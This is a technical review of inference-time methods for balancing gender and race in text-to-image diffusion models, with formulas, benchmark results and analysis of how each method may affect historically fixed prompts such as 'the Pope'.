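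As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published DoFaiR results for a projection or guidance method, though FairImagen's developers tested their 2025 projection method on historical prompts of their own. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading models on a later benchmark and found that the trade-off between factual accuracy and fairness varied from model to model. It compared whole models, so its results don't isolate the effect of a particular debiasing method. The effect of projection and guidance therefore has to be inferred from how these methods work.

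A written instruction becomes part of the prompt, so a model that understands language could, in principle, ignore "diverse" when the prompt is about the Founding Fathers. A calibration matrix alters the embedding and a guidance term alters the noise estimate, and nothing marks either change as an instruction that the image network could ignore. By this argument, projection and guidance should reduce historical accuracy more than written instructions do.

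The results for DALL-E 3 weaken the argument because the model could interpret the instruction but still followed it in many cases where it should not have. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes led to the same error, even after the language model had output the correct fact. Retrieved information about the event, along with a request to use it, helped most.

Stable Diffusion is the closer comparison because the 2023 teams developed their methods on models of this family. Its racial accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points, compared with more than 8 for DALL-E 3. A likely reason is that Stable Diffusion follows complicated instructions less reliably, so the request for diversity changed its images less. If so, the size of the loss depends on how strongly a method changes the images, and DoFaiR's figures can't be used as estimates for a different method.

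The calibration matrix could cause a fairly small loss of historical accuracy. It only slightly reduced the gender skew in images of professions, and it might change images of "the Pope" just as little. The prompt's other content, such as the setting and clothing associated with a historical event, could also help the image network draw the right people. But a matrix strong enough to balance the professions would put accuracy at greater risk.

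Guidance would probably reduce accuracy more, because it can push an image all the way to the chosen group. Some of DoFaiR's scores would not reflect this loss. For example, suppose only men took part in an event, and Fair Diffusion picks a gender with even odds and successfully applies it to everyone in each image. Half the images would show only men and half only women. Involved accuracy would average 50%, the same as if every image showed both genders.

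Diversity divergence, however, would be zero, because each image would show exactly one gender, as it should. If every image showed both genders, it would be 50%. Wan and colleagues designed this score for instructions that mix people within a picture, so it would not detect the effect of a method that varies them between pictures.

The remedy would not transfer easily either. If the software added "all the participants were men" to a prompt and then applied a projection, the projection would weaken that information. In the tests by Hirota and colleagues, the hard projection sometimes overrode the word "male" in a prompt, and there is no obvious reason a retrieved "men" would survive better.

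Fair Diffusion would steer images away from the added fact half the time, unless the software also used the fact to set the odds of the random draw. With embedding projection, the software would have to use the fact to decide whether to apply the matrix.

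## Steering toward a fixed target distribution, 2024 to 2026

Fair Diffusion meets its target only on average, because it picks a group at random for each image. Several later methods instead steer the network's internal activations. Some of them take the desired share of each group as an input, though most of the experiments aim for equal shares.

*Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a batch of images together until its mix of groups matches the target.

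### Matching a whole batch

Parihar and colleagues compare their method with sample guidance, their name for a version of the random draw that assigns each image a gender in advance, then uses a classifier to push the image toward it. They tested sample guidance on a model that generates celebrity faces, turning women into men. Faces that the classifier scored as ambiguous changed easily, but those it scored as clearly female came out distorted. By the time a classifier can detect gender in an unfinished face, some features have already formed, and sample guidance may have to undo them.

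Their own method, distribution guidance, fixes only the overall shares and leaves open which images change. It reads gender from the noise predictor's activations. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion first compresses its input and then expands it again, and researchers call the activations at the narrowest point h-space. At each denoising step, the software does the following:

1. Run the batch through the first half of the U-Net and record the activations h of each image.
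2. Use a small linear classifier to estimate the probability that each image will show a man or a woman.
3. Average these probabilities over the batch, which gives the predicted shares p̂.
4. Compute the loss L, the chi-square distance between p̂ and the target shares.
5. Replace h with h − γ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to h and γ sets the strength.
6. Run the second half of the U-Net on the new activations to get the noise estimate.

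The loss explains why ambiguous images change first. In its common form, the chi-square distance is Σ(p̂ₐ − pₐ)²/pₐ, where pₐ is the target share of group a. With two groups and an even target, this equals 4(p̂ − ½)², where p̂ is now the predicted share of men. Let pᵢ be the probability that image i shows a man, zᵢ the classifier's score for that image (the log-odds of pᵢ) and N the number of images. Then

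∂L/∂zᵢ = 8(p̂ − ½) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N

The factor 8(p̂ − ½) is the same for every image, and it is zero when the batch is balanced. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.24 for an image with a 60% chance of showing a man and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. The guidance therefore pushes the more ambiguous image about 24 times as hard.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Parihar and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 images generated from "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". They measured the result much as Chuang and colleagues did, by the distance from equal shares, but they averaged a classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels. For two groups the score runs from 0 to 0.707:

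| Method | "a photo of a doctor" | "a photo of a firefighter" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.355 | 0.235 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Sample guidance | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.015 | 0.093 |

Distribution guidance greatly improved the gender split in generated images, from about 75:25 to 51:49 for doctors and from 67:33 to 57:43 for firefighters. But sample guidance did almost as well, and Fair Diffusion did better on firefighters. The stronger evidence for adjusting the whole batch comes from the model of celebrity faces, which takes no prompt. Its gender score fell from 0.178 to 0.113 with sample guidance and to 0.049 with distribution guidance.

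The user sets the target, and the prompt does not change it. With an even target, the effect on the prompt "the Pope" is hard to predict. A batch of male popes is as far from the target as possible, which makes the shared factor large. But if the classifier is almost certain that every image shows a man, the other factor makes the push close to zero. The outcome would depend on how certain the classifier is in the early steps, when the faces are still forming.

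Parihar and colleagues did not test this. They generated doctors, firefighters and people in general, and used gender-specific prompts only to make training images. Their closest test of a factual association involved birds. Stable Diffusion usually draws "a photo of a duck" on water, but with guidance about half the ducks were on land. A duck on land is not a mistake, but the same procedure would apply to an association that ought to stay.

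### Keeping count across requests

Distribution guidance works best on large batches. When Parihar and colleagues reduced the batch from 100 images to two, the gender score on the face model worsened from 0.046 to 0.108. When someone asks a commercial service for one picture, the method has no batch to balance.

*FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a memory that groups similar prompts and records how many images in each group showed men and women. When a new prompt arrives, the software finds the matching group and steers the next image toward whichever gender is below its target share. If every edit works, ten images with an even target will include exactly five women, whereas ten independent random draws at even odds would do so only about 25% of the time.

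FairGen also adapts its guidance to each prompt. A language model writes a female and a male version of a prompt such as "A computer programmer works hard in office", and the difference between the noise estimates for the two versions gives the direction of the guidance. Kang and colleagues report that FairGen reduced gender bias by 68.5% on Stable Diffusion 2. Like Friedrich and colleagues, they consider fairness subjective and let the user choose the target distribution.

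The memory could make the results worse for a historical prompt. If earlier requests for popes all produced men and the target is an even split between men and women, the software will count this as an imbalance and steer the next image toward a woman.

### Directions learned without labels

Both methods need to know what "male" and "female" look like to the network. Parihar and colleagues get this from a trained classifier, whereas Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, get it from the image model alone. To find a direction for "female", they follow these steps:

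1. Generate 1,000 images from "a photo of a woman".
2. Add noise to the images and have the frozen model predict it from the less specific prompt "a photo of a person".
3. At the same time, add an adjustable vector c to the model's h-space activations.
4. Adjust c over 10,000 training steps to make the noise prediction as accurate as possible.

The shorter prompt leaves out the person's gender, so c has to supply it. This takes no labelled data, but someone still has to name the concept and write the two prompts.

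For each image, the software picks the male or female vector with equal probability and adds it to h at every step. Li and colleagues still draw the gender at random for each image and change only how the software steers the image toward it. Each vector is the same for every prompt. A vector learned from pictures of running dogs also produced running cats and people, so the "female" vector would presumably act on popes as well as on doctors.

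The test covered 36 professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured skew with the deviation ratio. For two groups, this is twice the distance of either share from one half, so 0 means equal shares and 1 means only one group appears. The average for gender fell from 0.68 to 0.17, equivalent to a change in the gender split from about 84:16 to 58:42. With 150 images per profession, a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.07 by chance. Among the professions shown, secretaries remained the most skewed, at 0.36, down from 0.64.

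Li and colleagues also tried prompts that include a request for balance, such as "a fair-gender doctor is operating a surgery". They added the vectors only because of that request, so this is a rare case in which the intervention depended on the prompt's wording. The deviation ratio for gender fell from 0.22 to 0.14. The researchers told the software which concept each prompt contained, so the experiment does not show whether software could identify the concept itself.

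### Pushing away without a target

*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeCoDi, a method with no target distribution. DeCoDi pushes every image away from a list of traits associated with the majority group. GPT-4o wrote the lists, and the one for nurses includes "woman", "long hair", "lipstick" and "nurturing demeanor". DeCoDi uses the same kind of guidance term as SEGA, but it doesn't pull images toward another group or stop pushing once the groups are even.

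Kupssinskü and colleagues tried three prompts on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and had two people label 200 images per prompt from each model:

| Prompt | Trait to avoid | Original model | With DeCoDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the face of a nurse" | female | 99.5% | 13% |
| "the face of firefighter" | White | 88.5% | 11.25% |
| "the face of a CEO" | elderly | 55.75% | 0.5% |

The method replaced one skew with another. Elderly CEOs fell from a little over half of the total to almost none, while young CEOs rose from 1% to 87.5%. Untargeted traits also changed, with elderly nurses rising from 2% to 33.5%.

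Kupssinskü and colleagues count these results as a success because the images became more diverse. But the improvement for nurses is modest when measured by distance from an even split, which fell from 49.5 percentage points to 37. Weaker steering might have brought the images closer to an even split, but the right strength probably differs by prompt.

### Balancing groups that nobody named

All these methods require someone to choose in advance which attribute to balance, such as gender, race or age. SelfDebias, the method introduced in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025), removes that requirement. It identifies groups in the model's own output and steers later images toward near-equal shares of those groups.

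The software generates 2,000 images from a prompt. Korada and colleagues found that the h-space activations for images of men and women did not form clearly separate clusters, so they train a small network to convert the activations into CLIP image embeddings, where the groups are easier to tell apart. A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into broad clusters, usually two to five, and splits these further where it finds more structure. Each cluster must contain at least 5% of the images.

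Each final cluster j gets a target share U(j) in proportion to 1/(dⱼ + 1), where dⱼ is the number of times the algorithm split a broad cluster to reach it. During generation, the software estimates the batch's share of each cluster, P(j), and changes the activations to reduce

KL(P‖U) = Σⱼ P(j) log[P(j)/U(j)]

which is zero when the batch matches the target.

The weights can make the target uneven for the groups people care about. Suppose the algorithm leaves one of two broad clusters whole and splits the other into three. The whole cluster has weight 1 and each of the three parts has weight ½, so the target shares are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. If the whole cluster happened to contain the men and the three parts the women, the method would aim for 40% men and 60% women, even though nobody chose that ratio.

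In the simplest test, the algorithm sorted faces into two clusters, which turned out to match gender. The distance from equal shares fell from 0.317 to 0.009, compared with 0.024 for distribution guidance. With more clusters, the distance was 0.015 for gender, but it fell only from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age. Image quality also worsened, as the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and reference images (lower is better), rose from 72 to 87.

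For occupations, Korada and colleagues reused the clusters from the prompt "a photo of a person". The deviation ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors, which is a change from an 89:11 split to 59:41, and from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians. In the same comparison, Chuang and colleagues' method lowered the ratio for doctors to 0.50 and made the images of analysts slightly more skewed than the original model's.

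Other tests used prompts with no obvious attribute to balance. For "a peaceful moment", 20 of Stable Diffusion's 32 images showed scenes without people, and SelfDebias reduced this to 16. For "a fantasy creature", it raised the share of humanoid figures from 30% to 40%. For "a photo of food on a table", the clusters separated vegetables from burgers, and the number of burgers in a sample of images rose from one to five.

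The goal is odd in the burger example, because burgers are one food among thousands and there is no reason for half the tables to have one. SelfDebias treats any difference in frequency as a bias because the cluster sizes are the only information it has. If someone asked for a clover leaf and the images split into three-leaf and four-leaf clovers, the method would push toward making four-leaf clovers common.

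For "the Pope", the result would depend on where the clusters came from:

- If the software clusters images of popes and the model draws only men, there is no cluster of women to balance. Korada and colleagues acknowledge that the method can balance only what the model already generates. It might even out something harmless, such as indoor and outdoor scenes.
- If the model wrongly draws women in 6% of its images of popes, they could be numerous enough to form a cluster. The method would then push toward more of these mistakes.
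- If the software reuses the clusters from "a photo of a person", it already has separate clusters for men and women, and would push popes toward both.

The method does not correct an attribute that never varies in the model's images. This can be an advantage over a fixed gender direction, but it also means that the method cannot help where a stereotype is complete. If the model never draws a female carpenter, clustering its images of carpenters will not reveal that women are missing.

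### When the guidance scale changes the mix

A method can hit its target and still miss it again when a user changes the guidance scale, because the scale also affects the demographic mix. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the error into two parts:

Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

Here Q_w is a group's share at guidance scale w, Q_ref is its share at a reference scale, and T is the target. Kim and colleagues call Q_ref − T the model bias, which most earlier methods try to reduce. They call Q_w − Q_ref the guidance bias, which can return whenever the scale differs from the reference.

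Guidance bias arises because guidance at scale w is meant to multiply each image's probability by f to the power w, where f measures how well the image matches the prompt. Suppose 60% of images show men before this multiplication, and f is 1.2 times as large for images of men as for images of women. The share of men then rises to 70% at a scale of 2.5, 85% at 7.5 and 94% at 12.5.

Kim and colleagues prove that the ratio between groups stays the same at every scale if f has the same distribution in each group at every denoising step, a condition they call strong demographic parity. Equal averages of f don't guarantee this. If f is always 1 for women, and is 0.5 for half the men and 1.5 for the other half, both averages are 1. But at a scale of 2, the average of f² is 1.25 for men and 1 for women, so the proportion of men rises. The proof applies to the distribution that guidance aims for,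 and they extend it to the images a sampler produces only under simplifying mathematical assumptions.

Classifier-free guidance never computes f directly, so the StayFair method adjusts the empty placeholder instead. Guidance subtracts the placeholder's noise estimate, and subtracting one that leans female pushes the image toward men. StayFair shifts the placeholder's embedding along the direction between "male" and "female", and searches for the size of shift that keeps the mix as steady as possible for the given prompt.

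Kim and colleagues found that guidance favours the majority group only in special cases, although it is often said to do so in general. They tested 100 combinations of occupation and wording on the image model FLUX.2. Raising the guidance scale strengthened the real-world majority in 96% of the cases where men were the majority, but in only 40% of those where women were. They attribute the difference to a placeholder that leans female. With four racial groups, the majority sometimes grew and sometimes shrank.

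StayFair roughly halved the drift on several models. The drift here is the difference between the highest and lowest share of women over five guidance scales, averaged over 33 occupations:

| Model | Ordinary guidance | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 15.9 points | 8.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, finetuned by the method of Shen and colleagues | 19.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, with edited cross-attention weights | 13.2 points | 7.6 points |

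A steady mix can still be very uneven. At the worst guidance scale for each occupation, FLUX.2 was on average 36 points from an even split with StayFair, or 86% one gender, and 44 points away with ordinary guidance. The search also requires many images for every prompt. A faster version needs only ten, but on new prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 it reduced the drift only from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

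Fair Diffusion also drifts. As the guidance scale rises, the prompt gains influence but the push toward the chosen gender stays equally strong, so the push fails more often. Over the five scales, its worst result for an occupation was on average 10.8 points from an even split, and adding StayFair reduced this to 6.9.

Used on an otherwise unmodified model, StayFair tries to preserve the mix that the model already produces for each prompt, with no parity target. That should make it fairly safe for "the Pope", because if the model draws only men at every guidance scale, there is no drift to correct. But if the model drew a few women as popes at a low scale and none at a high one, StayFair might hold back the correction that stronger guidance would have made.

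### What the targets depend on

The studies differ in where the target comes from, but they tested similar prompts:

| Method | What it aims for | Does the aim depend on the prompt? | Prompts in the tests of gender, race or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution guidance | shares set by the user | no | doctor, firefighter, person |
| FairGen | shares set by the user | no, but it counts separately for each group of similar prompts | 1,000 test prompts from ten domains, such as healthcare and finance |
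| Li and colleagues | equal odds for each image | no | 36 professions, and requests for balance |
| DeCoDi | fewer of the listed traits | yes, through a list for each occupation | nurse, firefighter, CEO |
| SelfDebias | near-equal shares of clusters | only if the clusters come from that prompt | faces and four occupations |
| StayFair | the model's own mix at a reference scale | yes | 33 occupations |

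Kang and colleagues tested the widest range of prompts, including detailed scenarios, but history is not among their ten domains. The experiments with the other five methods measured balance on prompts that leave the attribute open, so they give no error rate for prompts such as "a male doctor" or "the Pope". This includes the experiments with StayFair, although its design suggests it would do little damage to such prompts.

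Distribution guidance, FairGen and SelfDebias all accept unequal target shares, so a user who knows the true shares could enter them. An accurate target might correct a model that draws the wrong people for a historical event. Parihar and colleagues tried two strongly uneven targets on their model of celebrity faces, and the results suggest that the method is imprecise. The share was still about 12 points off for a target of 80% men, and about 23 points off for a target of 90% Black faces on a model that mostly draws White ones.

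## Projection tested on prompts that already fix the gender, 2025 and 2026

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested the projection method of the same name on three historical prompts. The images stayed mostly male, though the method made images of occupations much more balanced. Fu and colleagues conclude that the method adapts to what a prompt means. But it applies the same operation to every prompt, so there may be a simpler explanation.

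### How FairImagen changes the embedding

FairImagen works on Stable Diffusion 3. It starts with a small set of prompts that each name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and uses a technique called FairPCA to compute a projection from their embeddings. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps the d directions along which the embeddings vary most and drops the rest. FairPCA adds a penalty for keeping directions that separate the groups. It looks for a matrix P, with d perpendicular columns of length 1, that minimizes

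−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and B has one row for each group's average embedding. The first term is smallest when the kept directions carry most of the variation. The second term, weighted by λ, grows when the group averages still differ after the projection. (This requires measuring the averages from the overall mean. Otherwise the term would also penalize content that all groups share.)

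Since ‖BP‖² equals Tr(PᵀBᵀBP), the best P consists of the d eigenvectors of Σ − λBᵀB with the largest eigenvalues. Suppose the embeddings vary along three directions, with a variance of 5 for occupation, 3 for gender and 2 for setting, and we keep two of them. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps occupation and gender. If the penalty subtracts 4 from gender, its eigenvalue drops to −1, and FairPCA keeps occupation and setting.

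In this example, FairPCA deletes gender completely, whereas Chuang and colleagues' calibration matrix would only shrink it. FairPCA also deletes every other direction outside the top d. Fu and colleagues tried values of d from 200 to 2,000. Smaller values generally gave a more even mix of people, but the images were worse and matched the prompt less well.

To apply the projection, the software multiplies embeddings by PPᵀ. It does this to the embedding of each token and to the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarizes the whole prompt. It then adds noise to the pooled embedding:

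1. For each group g, subtract the overall average embedding from the group's average. The result is a direction ν_g.
2. Measure how far each of the group's training prompts lies along that direction.
3. When generating an image, pick a group and one of its distances δ at random, and add ε · δ · ν_g to the pooled embedding, where ε sets the strength.

This noise resembles Fair Diffusion's random push but acts on the embedding. It seems to account for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison, the gender score (0 for one gender only, 1 for an even split) was 0.455 with this noise, 0.167 with noise in arbitrary directions, and 0.136 without the projection.

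One way to correct gender and race together is to penalize differences between genders and differences between races separately, which gives three independent constraints for two genders and three races. Fu and colleagues instead treat the combinations, such as "Asian woman", as six groups. The averages of these groups give five independent constraints, so the projection also removes differences specific to a combination. Compared with separate penalties, the combined groups raised the gender score from 0.227 to 0.429 and lowered the race score slightly, from 0.345 to 0.325.

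### Scores on 100 occupations

Fu and colleagues tuned the method on 20 occupations and tested it on 100 others, with 12 images per prompt. DeepFace, a set of face classifiers, labelled gender and five racial groups. CLIP measured how well each image matched its prompt, and an automatic rating called MUSIQ measured image quality. Higher is better for all four scores:

| Correction | Gender balance | Race balance | Match to prompt | Image quality |
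|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Gender | 0.560 | not reported | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Race | not reported | 0.389 | 0.760 | 0.536 |
| Both | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.544 |

With two groups, the balance score is twice the share of the less common gender, so that share rose from about 8% to 28% on average. For race, if only one group has more than a fifth of the images, the scores mean that group's share fell from 85% to 69%.

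These figures somewhat understate the method's success, because with 12 images per prompt even a perfectly balanced generator would average only about 0.77 on gender.

Fu and colleagues report that FairImagen beat every other method that edits embeddings without retraining. However, its lead on gender over counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps gendered words to create balanced examples, was small and could be chance. Counterfactual data augmentation scored 0.547, and FairImagen's score varied by about 0.02 between random seeds. FairImagen's improvement over the original model clearly isn't chance.

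The highest score, 0.732, came from FairPrompt, which names a group in each image's prompt and divides the images evenly between groups. Fu and colleagues treat FairPrompt as an upper bound because people have to write the prompts.

### The Pope, the King of France and a blacksmith

The historical test used the prompts "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". FairImagen's images stayed predominantly male for all three. FairPrompt, which explicitly asked for women in some of its prompts, introduced some women.

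Fu and colleagues show the shares in a bar chart but give no exact figures or image counts. If they generated 12 images per prompt, as in the main experiment, the true share of women could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence) even if all 12 images showed men. The classifier adds some uncertainty too. *Embedding Arithmetic* found that DeepFace labelled gender correctly in 96% of portraits generated by FLUX.

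The blacksmith prompt is also less clear-cut than the other two, because some medieval women worked as smiths. Mostly male images are reasonable for it, but a few images of women would not be an error. All three prompts have subjects who were historically all or mostly male, so the test doesn't show what happens to a prompt whose subject is historically female.

That omission matters because FairImagen may be biased toward generating men. When Fu and colleagues varied the strength of the noise for firefighters from −5 to 15, negative values gave mostly men, the mix began to change substantially only at slightly positive values, and large positive values gave mostly women. They attribute this to the training prompts, most of which described men. Such a bias would make the method more likely to keep "the Pope" male than to keep "a Vestal Virgin", a priestess in ancient Rome, female.

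### Did the method adapt, or did the association survive?

Fu and colleagues argue that FairImagen adapts to the intent of a prompt. They write that when a prompt conveys a strong and justified gender preference, the method "does not override it unnecessarily".

Their best evidence is the contrast with modern occupations. They selected the occupations for which the original model drew mostly men, and FairImagen made those images considerably more balanced. If it can change the gender balance for a heavily male occupation but not for the Pope, perhaps it preserves something that distinguishes the two.

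Alternatively, a very strong association may survive a fixed operation, whether or not the association is justified. FairImagen's formulas have no term for intent, and they use the same matrix PPᵀ and the same noise distribution for every prompt. The projection removes differences between group averages, but the word "Pope" may still be associated with vestments, an older face and other details that go with men in the training images, and the image network can use those details to draw a man.

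A simple model shows how this could produce the observed results. Suppose a prompt still leans toward men by an amount b after the projection, and the noise pushes the embedding by 0.5 toward one gender or the other. If b is 0.3, a push toward women is large enough to overcome the lean, and half the images show women. If b is 0.9, the push is too small, and all the images show men. For a given b, the result is the same whether the prompt is about a pope or a carpenter.

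The contrast with occupations doesn't rule this out, because the share of men in the images is a poor measure of how strong an association is. Two prompts can both reach the maximum of 100% men even if one needs a much stronger intervention than the other before a woman appears.

FairPrompt's results also suggest that the resistance comes largely from the image model. FairPrompt ignores context and divides the requests evenly between men and women. It greatly improved the balance for the male-dominated occupations, but Fu and colleagues write that it only "slightly" increased the share of women for the historical prompts. Most of the other methods they tested also kept producing mostly men for the historical prompts.

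An unjustified association can be just as resistant to correction. *Embedding Arithmetic* adapted the method of Chuang and colleagues to FLUX.1-dev and generated 100 images for each of four occupations. It measured gender balance by entropy, which is 0 when every image shows the same gender and 1 for an even split. For mechanics, the entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.86, so the less common gender went from about 1% of the images to 28%. For nurses, the same correction left the entropy at 0.00, although there is no factual reason for every nurse to be a woman.

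One weakness of this comparison is that the correction was not applied to T5, the model's other text encoder, so the word "nurse" may still have affected the image through T5. Even then, the association would have survived for reasons unrelated to whether it was justified.

The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but the second explanation seems more likely because it needs only the operations that Fu and colleagues describe and also accounts for the other methods' results. They list as a limitation that FairImagen may work less well on prompts closely tied to a culture or a historical period, because removing bias could distort the meaning.

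### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would compare prompts that are equally resistant but differ in whether their gender is a matter of fact. It could work as follows:

1. In the unmodified model, push each prompt's embedding toward the other gender, and record how large a push it takes for half the images to change.
2. Pair each historical prompt with a modern occupation that needs a push of about the same size.
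3. Run FairImagen on both prompts in each pair with the same settings.
4. Compare the share of images that change gender.

If FairImagen adapts to intent, the occupation prompts should become balanced while the historical prompts paired with them stay unchanged. If only the strength of a prompt's association with gender matters, both prompts in a pair should change by about the same amount. With 200 images per prompt, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than ten percentage points.

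The test should also include subjects whose gender is certain but which the model may only weakly associate with that gender. Every doge of Venice was a man, but the model may have seen far fewer pictures of doges than of popes. If the strength of the association alone explains the results, FairImagen should make more mistakes on doges than on popes. These prompts matter most because a method that keeps the correct gender only for famous subjects would fail on many historical prompts.

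A quicker check would be to repeat the firefighter experiment with the prompt "the Pope", again varying the noise. If a moderately larger push produces female popes, the setting used in the historical test was probably just too weak to overcome the association.

### Keeping part of the gender component

Fu and colleagues reported no scores for prompts that state a gender, such as "a male doctor". Lian and colleagues reported such scores in March 2026 for a different projection method, which they call a closed-form solution because a formula gives the corrected embedding directly.

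For each prompt, a language model writes a version for every group and several rewordings, such as "a photo of a man doctor". The software averages the embeddings within each group, and the differences between these averages define the attribute directions. It then splits the prompt's embedding e, which has length 1, into two perpendicular parts. One part, e_A, lies along the attribute directions and has length a. The other, e_N, holds the remaining content and has length n. The corrected embedding is

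u = α · e_A/a + √(1 − α²) · e_N/n

If α equals a, nothing changes. If α is 0, the attribute part disappears, as in a hard projection. Values in between trade the two goals against each other. Lian and colleagues choose the value that satisfies

α/a = (1 − u·e) / (1 − n)

The left side is the share of the attribute part that remains. The right side is the loss of similarity to the original embedding, as a share of the loss that complete removal would cause. Setting them equal minimizes the larger of the two. The solution is

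α = (E − n√(E² − a²)) / (E² + n²), where E = a + (1 − n)/a

For example, if a is 0.6 and n is 0.8, then E is 0.933 and α is 0.239. The method keeps 0.239 of the original 0.6, or 40%.

The attribute directions are specific to each prompt, but the share of the attribute component that remains varies little. It approaches 38% when that component is very small and 50% when it makes up nearly the whole embedding. "A doctor", "a male doctor" and "the Pope" would therefore each lose between 50% and about 62% of their gender component. Lian and colleagues leave an embedding unchanged if it contains only attribute information, but real prompts will hardly ever meet that condition exactly.

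They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 34 occupations. For the prompts that state a gender, they named the one the original model already favoured, such as "a male doctor" or "a female nurse", because they expected debiasing to make that gender harder to produce. Three people then checked 500 images per method from five of these prompts. The table also includes SFID, an earlier method that replaces the embedding coordinates most closely tied to gender:

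| Method | Gender discrepancy, neutral prompts | Wrong gender when the prompt states one |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.479 | 24.6% |
| Hard projection | 0.396 | 46.6% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.415 | 43.4% |
| SFID | 0.411 | 32.8% |
| Closed-form method | 0.397 | 25.4% |

The closed-form method reduced skew on neutral prompts about as much as the hard projection did. On prompts that state a gender, it made only four more errors than the original model out of 500 images. With the hard projection, only 53% of images matched the stated gender. A model that ignored the words "male" and "female" and drew both equally often would get about 50%.

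Hirota and colleagues had already found that the hard projection can override a gender stated in the prompt. Neither result shows that FairImagen would fail in the same way, because both teams tested a different projection from FairImagen's on an older image model. But projections clearly don't preserve a justified gender in general.

The original model's error rate is surprisingly high, given that Hirota and colleagues found no errors with the same version of Stable Diffusion. Lian and colleagues chose the five prompts whose images CLIP had scored as the worst matches, which may explain part of the difference. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the percentages.

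The correction also made the images match their prompts less closely, which the gender errors don't show. Averaged over all 34 prompts that state a gender, the CLIP score for this match fell from 32.8 to 24.2. That drop of about a quarter is large, although the hard projection did worse, at 19.7. Lian and colleagues prove a limit on how much the correction can change an embedding, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task.

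The tests did not include prompts that specify the gender the model disfavours, such as "a female electrical engineer". The method would weaken that request too, and the image network's own bias would then favour a male engineer. The tests also did not include historical prompts. The language model could easily write "a photo of a female Pope", which would give the software a gender direction to shrink even though no such person has existed.

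### Letting a person set the correction

Two methods from spring 2026 leave more of the decision to the user. *Embedding Arithmetic*, published in April, adds a gender or race direction to the prompt's embedding instead of removing one. To find the direction for "female", it subtracts the embedding of a prompt such as "a doctor" from that of "a female doctor", repeats this for ten professions, averages the differences and scales the result to length 1. The corrected embedding is

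e_new = e + α · v

where v is the direction and α is a strength that the user sets. A lookup table holds 14 directions, for two genders, four races and their eight combinations. The software picks one for each image according to the shares the user wants.

The strength needed to change the gender varies by subject. In one test, carpenters changed to female at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses changed to male only at about 1.5. Above 3, the people in the images became less recognizable as carpenters or nurses. Using a strength of 1 for every prompt would therefore balance carpenters more easily than nurses. These thresholds are rough, because a strength of 1.25 produced a fair number of male nurses in the main experiment.

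That experiment used firefighters, mechanics, flight attendants and nurses. "Mechanic" was also one of the ten professions used to derive the directions, so only the other three were new to the method. On FLUX.1-dev, gender entropy rose from 0.08 to 1.00 for mechanics and from 0.00 to 0.95 for nurses, so the less common gender made up about 37% of the nurses. The results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 were less consistent, and entropy for flight attendants reached only 0.39.

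The study measured whether the images still showed the right profession by averaging three image-recognition models' confidence in answering "yes" to questions such as "Is the person in this image a nurse?" For nurses on FLUX.1-dev, the average stayed at 0.57. The question deliberately omits gender, so the score would not detect a man drawn in response to "a female nurse".

The main experiments included no prompt that fixes a person's gender or race. A user can exempt the prompt "the Pope" by setting α to zero, but at the fixed strength of 1.25 the software would add the same directions to it as to "a nurse". The sweep of strengths could help here, since it provides the measurement needed to match historical prompts with modern ones.

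Lee and Kim (2026), in *DebFilter*, published in May, give the user control over individual words. Their method changes only the embedding of a chosen token, such as "doctor", and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. They compute the change by comparing a neutral prompt with one that names the other gender:

1. Run the image network on both prompts and record the outputs of the cross-attention layers, which feed the prompt into the image.
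2. For each layer, find the value for "doctor" that would bring the neutral prompt's output as close as possible to the other prompt's.
3. Find the single token embedding that best reproduces these values across all the layers.
4. Subtract the original embedding of "doctor", and average the resulting offsets over several occupations.

The best value in step 2 is ΣAᵢrᵢ / ΣAᵢ², where Aᵢ is the token's weight at position i in the image and rᵢ is the part of the desired output there that the other tokens don't supply. Positions where "doctor" has more weight count for more.

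Lee and Kim computed one gender offset from three occupations (CEO, firefighter and driver). Adding the offset pushes images toward women, and subtracting it pushes them toward men. The user chooses the attribute, the word, the direction and the share of images to change.

The test used 120 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images per occupation. Bias was measured on the same scale as the deviation ratio (0 for an even split, 1 for one gender only). It fell from 1.000 to 0.050 for mechanics and from 0.950 to 0.050 for nurses, but rose from 0.317 to 0.417 for hairdressers.

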